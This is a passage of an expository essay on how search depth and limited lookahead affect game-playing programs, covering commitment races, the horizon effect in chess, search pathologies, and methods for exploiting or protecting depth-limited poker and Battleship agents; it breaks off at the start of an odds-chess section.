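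Kokotajlo argues that even systems clever enough to foresee the danger of these commitments would make them sooner than is good for them collectively, because they would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the advantage of committing first. He also thinks the rarity of threats and costly fights among people may not carry over to programs, because a program can bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and reputation may restrain it less. He presents these arguments tentatively and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

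A race to commit first can also fail to start because the players' risks differ. *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996) studies two firms that can each either fix their output early or wait. Committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs, and by the paper's criterion for selecting an equilibrium, only the low-cost firm commits. The firms can settle who leads this way because they know which of them has more to lose. The players in Chicken have identical payoffs, so they can't decide who should go first by comparing risks.

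If players could still withdraw their commitments during a waiting period, two drivers would have time to notice that both had removed their steering wheels. But each would then want to be the one who refuses to withdraw. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side's commitments can't influence it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the method might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from leading to disaster, but no longer thought it made the other side's influence easy to resist.

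## Chess programs that search to a fixed depth

A chess program searches again before every move, so it follows a policy rather than a plan. If it makes no random choices, its policy depends mainly on how deep it searches and how it evaluates positions. An opponent that knows both can predict its moves.

The classic method is *minimax search*. A program that searches d plies applies its evaluation function to the position at the end of every sequence of d moves. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The proof of Zermelo's theorem works the same way, but starts from final results instead of estimates.

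### A pawn that costs a queen

Suppose that the evaluation function only counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. The agent searches three plies, and its queen can take an unguarded pawn. If it does, the opponent can cut off the queen's retreat with a quiet move, one that captures nothing, and take the queen a move later whatever the agent does. The table shows the agent's gain or loss in material:

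| Agent's move | Opponent's reply | After three plies | After four plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the pawn | cuts off the queen | +1 | −8 |
| takes the pawn | anything else | +1 | +1 |
| leaves the pawn | anything | 0 | 0 |

The agent searches three plies ahead and finds that taking the pawn gains one point however the opponent replies, so it takes the pawn. A four-ply search would reject the same move, valuing it at −8, because the opponent captures the queen on the fourth ply. On the agent's next turn, its search reaches that capture, but by then every move loses the queen.

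An opponent that searches five plies can find this line a move earlier, when it can still guard the pawn. But minimax search assumes that the agent would decline the pawn, so guarding it and offering it both score 0, and the opponent has no reason to prefer the offer. To set the trap deliberately, the opponent must also know that the agent searches only three plies. The opponent loses nothing by offering the pawn in this example, but in other positions it would have to give something up to set the trap, and would end up worse off if the agent searched deeper than expected.

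### The horizon effect

One remedy is *quiescence search*, which continues past the fixed depth until the position is quiet enough to evaluate, rather than stopping in the middle of an exchange. In its simplest form, it looks only at captures beyond that depth. This would save the queen in the example, because the capture that loses it comes immediately after the third ply. It wouldn't help a program that searched only one ply, because the opponent's next move, which cuts off the queen, isn't a capture.

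In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named this kind of error the *horizon effect*. In its best-known form, a program makes pointless delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond the depth of its search.

Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example with a three-ply search. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and White can't prevent it. If the bishop retreats immediately, a black pawn advances and traps it, and the search detects the loss. But White can first attack a knight by pushing a different pawn. Black takes that pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. The quiescence search then ignores the pawn advance that traps the bishop, because it isn't a capture. The program therefore gives up a pawn in the mistaken belief that this saves the bishop. On its next turn it finds the same threat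 and gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The programmer Richard Greenblatt had tried to prevent the horizon effect by searching two plies further along the line the program intended to play. Berliner objected that the extra search exposes threats that take one move to carry out, but not threats that take two. In a 1992 encyclopedia article that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

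A program can also take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two steps from promotion. A program searching three plies pushes it at once, because Black must then give up a knight for it. White must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first made two bishop moves, which Black couldn't prevent, the pawn would become a queen and Black would get nothing for it. The program wins only the knight because its search doesn't reach the promotion.

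### Humans who planned beyond the horizon

When Berliner wrote, the best programs searched about five plies, and he estimated that a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game. Human players often looked further ahead than the programs did, and some learned to exploit this.

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, republished a 1983 article describing how he saved a lost endgame against a commercial chess computer. His king could take a knight in the corner, but the computer's king would then advance and help its pawns to win. Friedel moved his king away instead, which achieved nothing on the board. The computer could still have won by advancing its king, but its search found that Friedel's king would then return to take the knight. It gave up a pawn to delay this, then another two moves later, and could no longer win.

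The trick depended on the computer's exact search depth. Friedel explained that if his king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have seen that it couldn't save the knight, and would have won without trying to save it. His move risked nothing, since correct play would have beaten him anyway.

Stronger players slowly built up advantages that would matter only after more moves than the program could search. They also avoided exchanges, because a program can search deeper when there are fewer pieces and so fewer moves to consider. The results were mixed. Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings in his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue and lost, and he wrote afterwards that this way of playing didn't suit him. But in 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz 4–4.

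Modern chess engines no longer fail in this way. Friedel's article includes another test position, in which Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs in 1983 instead blocked the attacking bishop with four pawns, one after another, and ended up with a draw. When Friedel republished the article, he tried to recreate this with an engine on the web page, but it won the position even with a thousandth of a second per move. Strong human players now need an engine to start with fewer pieces to have a reasonable chance against it.

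### Losing to a short threat while looking far ahead

Search depth can't be summed up in one number if a program follows some lines much further than others. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied the harm this can do in chess. They call a position a *level-k trap* if a player who moves into it can then be forced to lose within k plies. The level is always odd, because the opponent makes both the first and the last of these moves. A minimax search of k + 1 plies, starting before the mistake, will find the trap. The queen in the earlier example falls into a milder version of a level-3 trap, in which the player loses material rather than the game.

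Ramanujan and colleagues looked for traps in 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random games. After 47 plies, about 12 per cent of positions in the grandmaster games allowed a move into a trap of level 5 or less, and in the partly random games the figure was as high as 15 per cent. A position counts if even one legal move leads into a trap, however bad that move looks, so these figures don't mean that the grandmasters were likely to go wrong.

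They then tested UCT, a method that had recently brought great progress in Go. UCT treats the choice of a move as a bandit problem. It simulates many continuations, favoring moves that have done well so far, and averages the results. With unlimited simulations, its estimates converge to the minimax values. The table gives its estimates for one position at each level, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The correct value of every trap move is −1.

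| Level of the trap | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but the difference was tiny at levels 5 and 7. Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap as lost. For the deeper traps, its estimate mostly stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 trap.

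UCT failed even though it looked far enough ahead. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95 per cent of its time on positions more than seven plies ahead, and some simulations went 20 plies deep. An opponent that searched every line to eight plies would look less far ahead by this measure but would still win. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that UCT did better in Go because Go depends on territory across the whole board and games rarely end abruptly.

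The experiments used only a few positions and a version of UCT from 2010. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero combined a related tree search with a neural network that evaluates moves and positions, and it played chess at least as well as the best minimax programs of its time. Sampling can therefore work in chess if something such as a neural network guides the search towards the dangerous moves.

### What one more ply is worth

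The simplest way to measure the value of depth is to play a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply further. Ken Thompson did this in 1982 with Belle, a chess machine that he and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson's versions searched three to eight plies and played 20 games per match. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version.

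On average, an extra ply was worth 246 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. A player with that advantage should score about 80 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A second experiment with Belle gave 217 points per ply, and similar experiments with other programs in the 1990s gave between 195 and 232. None of these experiments clearly showed that the benefit shrinks as the search gets deeper.

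These matches were too short to show it, as Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, pointed out. By his formula, a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true advantage anywhere between about 40 and 480 points. He estimated that at least 1,000 games per match were necessary and ran the experiment again with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. He later extended every match to 3,000 games, and Haworth, in *Self-Play* (2003), published the full results:

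| Plies searched | Deeper version won | Drawn | Shallower version won | Advantage in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

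Comparing every second match, Haworth calculated with more than 99.9 per cent confidence that the deeper version's score falls. It wins less and draws more, while the shallower version keeps winning about one game in nine. In the last match, the shallower version won or drew 65 per cent of the games. Looking further ahead is an advantage here, but it falls far short of defeating every plan the other side finds.

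It is less clear that depth itself is losing its value. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* quotes the objection that going from 5 plies to 6 adds 20 per cent to the depth, while going from 11 to 12 adds only 9 per cent, so a fair test would compare the advantage of 6 plies over 5 with that of 12 over 10. Heinz cites an experiment in which Crafty chose a new move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions with each additional ply, and this rate hardly fell between 9 and 14 plies. Presumably many of the new moves were only slightly better than the old ones, or no better.

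A ply is also an inconsistent unit. Fritz extended some lines beyond its nominal depth and cut others short, and later programs are much more selective. According to a reply to jack512 in *Computer Chess Strength*, an undated forum thread, an extra ply in such programs is worth only about 50 points.

### Games in which deeper search decides worse

Around the time of Thompson's first experiment, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered games in which a deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of these games, in which the choice of move becomes more random as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. One of Nau's later examples was a game that Judea Pearl had designed to study how efficiently programs search.

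A simplified game shows how this can happen. Every position offers two moves, and the final results are random and independent. The player to move has a win in 61.8 per cent of positions. This proportion is the same at every ply because a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, which has probability 0.618 × 0.618, or 0.382. The evaluation function labels each position as won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

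Now take a position in which exactly one of the two moves wins, and let the program toss a coin if both look equally good. This is how often it finds the winning move:

| Plies searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the winning move | 90% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 81% |

The extra plies reduce accuracy because minimax search combines many judgements, and a single error can change the result. To recognize a lost position one ply before the edge of the search, the program must judge both of the following positions correctly. It judges each correctly 90 per cent of the time, but both correctly only 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so its error rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Positions with two winning moves become easier to judge, but they are too rare to make up for the added errors.

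The problem mostly does not occur in chess, and Zuckerman and colleagues note that in all popular games, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. One reason is that chess positions a move apart share most of their features. A chess programmer makes this point in the forum thread *Pathology on Game trees*, arguing that the theory wrongly treats the evaluations of such positions as independent. If the program in the simplified game always evaluated the two following positions either both correctly or both wrongly, its error rate for the lost position would stay at 10 per cent.

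Chess programs also use graded evaluations rather than just "won" and "lost". *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modelling evaluations and their errors as real numbers is enough to remove the pathology. Traps, the sudden losses that UCT tends to miss, probably also make depth more valuable to a minimax program. A search that reaches a checkmate has an exact result instead of an estimate, and a deeper search reaches more checkmates.

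Deeper search can also mislead an agent that has no opponent. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) showed this for programs that look for a short path, even if their estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. Suppose the route to the left takes 6 steps and the route to the right takes 8. Looking one step ahead, the program adds that step to its estimate of the remaining distance and gets 4 for the left and 5 for the right, so it correctly goes left. Looking two steps ahead, it gets 6 for the left, which is the true length, but still 5 for the right, so it goes right. The deeper search corrected the estimate for the left route but left the estimate for the right route too low, so the shorter route looked longer. A later paper, *Thinking Too Much*, investigated the effect on maps from commercial computer games, where characters have to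 choose a direction quickly and a deeper search can waste time as well as lead them the wrong way.

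## Poker against, and by, players with limited lookahead

A chess program can assign a single number to each position because both players see the same board. In poker, the value of a position also depends on which cards the other player probably holds and how that player will bet later in the hand. An opponent that looks further ahead can therefore make a poker player's evaluations wrong by playing differently than the player assumed, which has no equivalent in chess.

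Kroer and Sandholm model this attack as a Stackelberg commitment. The opponent, which can analyse the whole game, first fixes a strategy, usually a mixed one. The agent knows this strategy and uses it to work out which hidden cards are likely, but it looks only k steps ahead and relies on its evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. In a zero-sum game, committing to a strategy can't earn the opponent more than the value of the game against an agent that replies perfectly, but it can earn more against an agent with this limited lookahead.

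### A bluff that looks free

Kuhn poker, a standard test game, uses a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts 1 into the pot and gets one card. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player checks or bets 1, and if they bet, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

If the opponent moves first and both sides play optimally, the opponent loses 1/18 per hand on average. In one equilibrium, the opponent always checks, and if the agent then bets, it calls with every king, a third of its queens and no jacks. The agent looks one step ahead and takes its evaluations from this equilibrium, so they are exact. Suppose the agent holds the jack and the opponent has checked. If the agent also checks, it loses 1. The agent values a bet at 0 against a queen, because the opponent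 folds queens two times in three, and at −2 against a king. The two cards are equally likely, so betting averages −1, the same as checking.

The opponent can break this tie by betting with one king in a hundred. A check then makes a king slightly less likely than a queen, so the agent estimates that a bluff is worth −0.995 and bluffs with every jack. But the opponent has also committed to calling with every queen, so each bluff loses 2. The opponent now wins 0.165 per hand on average instead of losing 0.056.

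An agent that looked two steps ahead would notice the calls and stop bluffing. This matches Kroer and Sandholm's experiments, where, with exact equilibrium values, the second player in Kuhn poker lost more than necessary if it looked one step ahead but got the value of the game if it looked two steps ahead.

### Computing the best trap

To find such strategies in general, the opponent can start by choosing a set A of actions that it wants the agent to prefer. Let x be the opponent's strategy, written as the probability of each sequence of its own actions. Let V(a, x) be what action a looks worth to the agent, which is the sum of its evaluations k steps later, weighted by the chance of reaching each position. The opponent then maximizes its own payoff, subject to two conditions at each of the agent's decisions:

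V(a, x) = V(a′, x) if a and a′ are both in A,

V(a, x) ≥ V(b, x) + ε if a is in A and b is not.

Here ε is a small positive number. Both conditions are linear in x, so *linear programming*, a standard and fast optimization method, can find the best strategy for a given A. In the Kuhn poker example, A contains bluffing with the jack but not checking with it, and the second condition forces the opponent to bet occasionally when it holds a king.

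If A contains several actions for the same decision, the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties. The cautious assumption is that it picks the tied action that is worst for the opponent. The linear program can also solve this case, which is a zero-sum game between the opponent and the tie-breaking rule. Under this rule, if the opponent in Kuhn poker never bet a king and left the agent's actions with a jack exactly tied, the opponent would get only the value of the game, −1/18.

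Choosing A is the hard part because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Kroer and Sandholm add a yes-or-no variable for each of the agent's actions, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer program. A solver can then search over the sets without listing them all.

The opponent doesn't need this search if the agent can see everything and looks only one step ahead, because the opponent's strategy then has no effect on which actions the agent prefers. The opponent can find its best strategy in polynomial time, provided the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule or against the opponent. Kroer and Sandholm prove that the problem is NP-hard in all other cases, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found such a method.

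An agent that breaks ties in the opponent's favour makes the computation harder than a hostile one. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. Chance picks one of many clauses, such as "x or y or not z". The agent, which has no preference, points to one of the clause's three parts, and the opponent must declare the variable in that part true or false without knowing which clause chance picked. The opponent wins 1 if its declaration makes the part true. A helpful agent always points to a part that the opponent will make true, if there is one, so the opponent's best expected payoff is the largest share of clauses that can all be true at once. Unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time solution, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 7/8 of this payoff.

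These results are about finding the best trap in the worst case, and a merely profitable trap may be much easier to find. Kroer and Sandholm's program solved every version of Kuhn poker in under 0.2 seconds. It solved most versions of KJ, a game they devised with two kings, two jacks and 199 positions, in under 2 seconds. But it found no solution within two hours for Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with 1,935 positions.

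### Depth and evaluation errors

Kroer and Sandholm then added random errors to the equilibrium values and averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In Kuhn poker, the opponent won more as the errors grew, whether the agent looked one or two steps ahead.

The results for KJ are less clear. In the 2015 conference version, Kroer and Sandholm reported that an agent looking two steps ahead did worse than one looking a single step ahead, and called this the first known lookahead pathology in a game with hidden information. In the 2020 version, looking one step ahead was significantly worse than looking two when the errors were small, and about equally good when they were large. No pathology appeared in either version under a more realistic model of the errors, in which evaluations become more accurate towards the end of the game. So the experimental evidence for this pathology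 is weak.

A simplified version of an example from the 2015 paper shows that exact equilibrium values are not always enough to protect the agent. The opponent can stay out and win 1, or enter. If it enters, the agent can end the game at 0 or continue. If the agent continues, the opponent chooses between losing 100 to the agent and winning 100 from it.

At the last position, the opponent would collect 100 rather than pay it. But if the opponent stays out and the agent would have ended the game, the opponent's last choice is never reached and doesn't affect its payoff, so even "pay 100" can be part of an equilibrium. An evaluation function based on this equilibrium values the last position at 100 for the agent. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore continues, and the opponent collects 100. Kroer and Sandholm show that a longer version can mislead an agent with any finite lookahead. In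 the short version, the agent could avoid this mistake by using values from an equilibrium in which both players also choose sensibly in positions they don't expect to reach.

### Why one value per position is not enough

The poker program Libratus, which defeated top human players in 2017, looked up its moves in a precomputed table for the first half of each hand and searched to the end of the hand in the second half. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) wanted a program that could search from the start of the hand without having to reach the end.

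They explain the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The agent chooses first but keeps its choice hidden. The best mixed strategy for both players is rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. If the opponent plays this way, the agent averages 0 points whatever it chooses.

Suppose the agent searches one step ahead and uses these equilibrium values at the edge of its search. All three choices look worth 0, so every strategy looks equally good, including always playing scissors, which loses 2 per round to an opponent that notices. Choosing each action a third of the time loses ⅓ per round to an opponent that always plays rock. The values are exact as long as the opponent doesn't adapt, but the agent can't use them to find a strategy that keeps the opponent from gaining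 by adapting.

The agent has the correct equilibrium value of every position but still can't work out how often to choose each action, so this problem is different from the horizon effect in chess.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues solve this by giving the opponent one more choice at the edge of the search. The opponent picks one of several strategies for the rest of the game, and each gives the position a different value. This table shows the agent's payoffs if the list contains the three simplest strategies:

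| Agent's hidden choice | Equilibrium value | Opponent continues with rock | Opponent continues with paper | Opponent continues with scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The opponent must make the same choice in all positions it can't tell apart, because otherwise it could always beat the agent's hidden choice. The agent then finds the mixture with the best worst case over the last three columns, which is 40, 40 and 20 per cent. With any other mixture, the opponent could win on average by choosing one of these continuations.

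The protection depends on which continuations are on the list. If the list left out scissors, the agent would play paper 80 per cent of the time and scissors 20 per cent, expecting to win at least 0.4 per round. An opponent that always played scissors would instead win an average of 1.6 per round. Brown and colleagues prove that the agent can recover an equilibrium strategy if the list contains every strategy that involves no randomness and the agent knows the resulting values, but in poker such a list would be far too long.

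In practice, they found that fewer than ten continuations often sufficed. One reason is that the opponent chooses separately in each situation it can distinguish, so ten continuations in 100 situations give it 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. They created the continuations in two ways, both starting from a rough precomputed strategy for the whole game. For the second betting round, they used this strategy and three altered versions, one that folded more often, one that called more often and one that raised more often. For the first round, they searched with one continuation, computed the opponent's approximate best response to the result, added that response to the list and repeated this until they had ten.

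The experiment measured exploitability in a shortened form of Texas hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The program had prepared for opening bets of half the pot and the whole pot, but had to respond to a bet of three-quarters of the pot. With one continuation, searching made the program easier to exploit than treating the bet as one of the two prepared sizes. With 16 continuations, the program was almost as hard to exploit as if it had prepared for that bet.

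Brown and colleagues also built Modicum, a program for full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and tested it against two earlier champions. The next table gives its winnings per hand, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets).

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy, no search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
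| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Modicum's margins were small, but its opponents had used far more computation. Baby Tartanian8 needed about two million processor-core hours to prepare its strategy and Slumbot 250,000, while Modicum needed 700 and played on a four-core processor. Neither opponent searched during play. In 2019 the same method became a key part of Pluribus, the first program to beat top human players at no-limit hold'em with more than two players.

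DeepStack, an earlier poker program, avoided the problem differently. It learned values that depend on what each player believes about the other's cards, so the values change when the agent's strategy does. Learning them took more than a million core hours, because the program had to estimate values for a vast range of possible beliefs.

### Starting a search in the middle of a game

A program that searches again during a hand also needs to allow for what the opponent may have done earlier. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a variant of matching pennies. The opponent hides a coin, heads or tails up, and the agent guesses which. A correct guess of heads earns 1, a correct guess of tails earns 2, and a wrong guess earns nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two-thirds of the time, and the agent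 averages 2/3.

If the agent begins its search after the opponent has hidden the coin and assumes that it shows heads with the equilibrium probability of 2/3, both guesses appear to have an expected payoff of 2/3. The search may therefore settle on always guessing tails. An opponent can exploit this reliance on the equilibrium belief by always hiding heads, and the agent then wins nothing.

The standard remedy is a *gadget*, an extra decision for the opponent that the agent adds at the start of its search. For each hidden state, the opponent can either play on or stop and take what it could have got against the agent's precomputed strategy. If the agent finds an equilibrium of this modified game, its new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, but it may be no better. If the precomputed strategy in the coin game guesses heads half the time, it guarantees 1/2, and searching with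 the gadget gives the agent the same strategy again, even though a different one would guarantee 2/3.

Several recent programs search without the full protection of a gadget. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself, and it also searches during play. Kubicek and colleagues describe it as superhuman and explain that its search takes a single learning step away from the trained strategy. The size of the step limits both how much worse the strategy can become and how much it can improve.

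Kubicek and colleagues instead let the program take many steps, with a penalty for moving away from the trained strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε, no payoff is larger than R, and η is the weight of the penalty, they prove that the exploitability of the new strategy is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η).

With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 1, the bound is 0.21. It is loose, but it shows that a nearly perfect strategy can't become much worse if the program recomputes its strategy for the whole game. If the program searches only part of the game with fixed beliefs, it can become more exploitable than the bound allows. The method can also be combined with a gadget. In Battleship, a program that searched during play won more than 80 per cent of its games against an opponent that didn't.

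Even a single value for each position can work well in practice. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. At the edge of its search, Obscuro uses the evaluation function of Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes both players see the whole board. The paper suggests that letting players choose among continuations could reduce the theoretical problems this causes. Despite Obscuro's strength against humans, an opponent who knew its strategy might be able to exploit it.

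### Searching for an opponent's mistakes

Agents with limited lookahead can also exploit weak opponents. An equilibrium strategy protects these agents, but it often wins only slowly against weak players. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, gave the agent a model of how its opponent plays. The agent assumes that the opponent follows this model within the search and that both sides play perfectly beyond it. If the model is right and the values at the search's depth limit are exact, the agent gets at least the value of the game.

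The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the agent achieved against an opponent that played completely at random. The last column shows the most the agent could achieve without taking any risk, by playing the equilibrium strategy that did best against this opponent.

| Game | Looks 1 action ahead | Looks 3 ahead | Looks 5 ahead | Best equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 32.6% |
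| Goofspiel with 6 cards, a bidding game | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 45.9% |

Looking further ahead didn't always help against other opponents. A deeper search can lead the agent to exploit an early mistake and so miss a much bigger one that the opponent would have made in another part of the game.

Slumbot's author gave Milec and colleagues the strategy of one version of the program. Their method won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it, with a margin of error of 137. Two earlier methods had won 1,388 and 1,259. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750. Modicum had won 11 per hand without access to Slumbot's strategy, though possibly against a different version. Slumbot was therefore hard for another strong program to beat, but it lost heavily to an attacker that knew its strategy, even one that searched only part of the game.

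### How exploiting an opponent creates a weakness

These counter-strategies can do badly when their model of the opponent is wrong. If the agent in matching pennies models its opponent as playing heads 60 per cent of the time, it expects to win 0.2 per round by always playing heads, but it loses 1 per round if the opponent actually plays tails. Kroer and Sandholm's exploiter runs the same risk if it misjudges the agent's evaluation function.

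A *restricted Nash response* limits this risk. The agent assumes that it faces the modelled opponent with probability p, and otherwise a perfect opponent that knows the agent's strategy. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest average payoff. In matching pennies with the 60 per cent model, always playing heads averages 0.2p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 5/6. An agent that is less certain should keep tossing a fair coin.

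The value of p also limits how exploitable the agent can become. Let G be the agent's gain against the modelled opponent and E its exploitability, both measured from the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy would guarantee the agent the value of the game against both opponents. The strategy it chooses must therefore do at least as well on average:

pG − (1 − p)E ≥ 0, so E ≤ G × p/(1 − p).

At p = 5/6, the limit is five times the gain against the model. In the matching pennies example, this is 5 × 0.2 = 1, exactly what an agent that always plays heads can lose. At p = 1/2, the agent never risks more than it gains.

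Larger games often allow a better trade-off between gain and exploitability. When Milec and colleagues combined this approach with limited search in Leduc hold'em, the agent's exploitability at p = ½ rarely reached a tenth of its gain. The agent could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. However, errors in the values at the edge of the search raise the limit on exploitability. When the modelled opponent was close to optimal and the values were approximate, the agent's exploitability could exceed its gain.

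The usual gadgets don't work properly here because they only ensure that the agent's strategy doesn't get worse, while an exploiting agent has to measure how much worse it gets. In one small game where the true loss against a perfect opponent was 3, one common gadget estimated it as 3.5 and another as 2. Overstating the loss makes the agent miss chances to exploit the opponent, and understating it makes the agent take more risk than it intended. Milec and colleagues avoid this by keeping the earlier part of the game in each new search. The extra computation is manageable in short games such as poker, but not in long ones such as Stratego.

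If the players meet repeatedly, the agent can also control its risk by tracking how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2015 that an agent can safely depart from equilibrium if it never risks more than that amount.

### Mistakes beyond the edge of the search

The 2021 method assumes perfect play beyond its search depth, so it can't exploit mistakes the opponent will make there. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, demonstrate this with a game of Battleship on a two-by-two board. Each player hides a one-square ship, and the agent shoots first. The opponent shoots at random but always leaves the top-left square until last. An agent that hides its ship there will always win, because it needs at most four shots to find the opponent's ship and takes its fourth shot before the opponent does.

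The table gives the agent's average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. With best play on both sides, the average is 0.25.

| Opponent's moves within the search | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2025 method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the older method, the agent has to choose where to put the ship before its search reaches the opponent's revealing shots. The new method uses *matrix-valued states*, which extend the choice among continuations to both players. At the edge of the search, each player picks a strategy from a short list, and a table gives the payoff for every pair. In the part of the calculation where the opponent follows the model, the opponent's list contains only the modelled strategy, so the values include the mistakes that strategy makes later. In the other part, the opponent can choose freely from its list.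 The agent still sets p to control how much it relies on the model.

In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues gave the agent just two strategies for the rest of the game, a timid one that checks and folds and an aggressive one that bets and calls. They then set p to 1, so that the agent trusted the model completely:

| Modelled opponent | 2021 method wins | 2025 method wins |
|---|---|---|
| Timid in the first round, aggressive in the second | 1 | 2.3 |
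| The same, but folds to bets in the second round | 1 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive in the first round, timid in the second | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 randomly generated opponents, on average | 2.475 | 2.536 |

The new method's benefit depends on when the opponent makes mistakes. It won much more against the first two opponents, who made exploitable mistakes in the second round. Against random opponents, who make mistakes throughout the game, the improvement was only about 2.5 per cent.

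Short lists also limit how safe the agent can be. If the lists contain every deterministic strategy that could be worth playing, the method produces an exact restricted Nash response. But even on a five-by-five Battleship board with two small ships, this could require about 10²⁵ strategies. With only two strategies in Leduc hold'em, the agent couldn't find an unexploitable strategy at any value of p, including p = 0, where it ignores the model. To play safely, the agent therefore needs a list that covers the ways a perfect opponent might respond.

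The agent can do well with a short list of strategies if the opponent's weakness is simple. Milec and colleagues tested an agent with three strategies and a two-move lookahead on a five-by-five board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of play. The agent correctly hid a ship in the corner that the opponent always left until last. They then let the opponent shoot at that corner 5 per cent of the time, and estimated the values at the edge of the search by playing out sample games. The agent found the best placement in 83 of 100 trials with one sample per position, and every time with five.

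## Odds chess: a stronger planner that starts behind

In *odds chess*, the stronger player gives up one or more pieces before the first move. Here the human is the agent, and the opponent giving up pieces is an engine that looks much further ahead. Nobody has proved that an extra rook wins, but strong players consider it a winning advantage and engines evaluate it as one. If they are right, the human has a policy that wins whatever the engine does, and the engine can win or draw only if the human fails to find it.

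The strongest odds-givers are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of the same type as AlphaZero. Volunteers adapted it to several handicaps, and anyone can play these bots on the free website Lichess. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman chooses their settings and runs them on his home computers.

### Thirty-one games in Jerusalem

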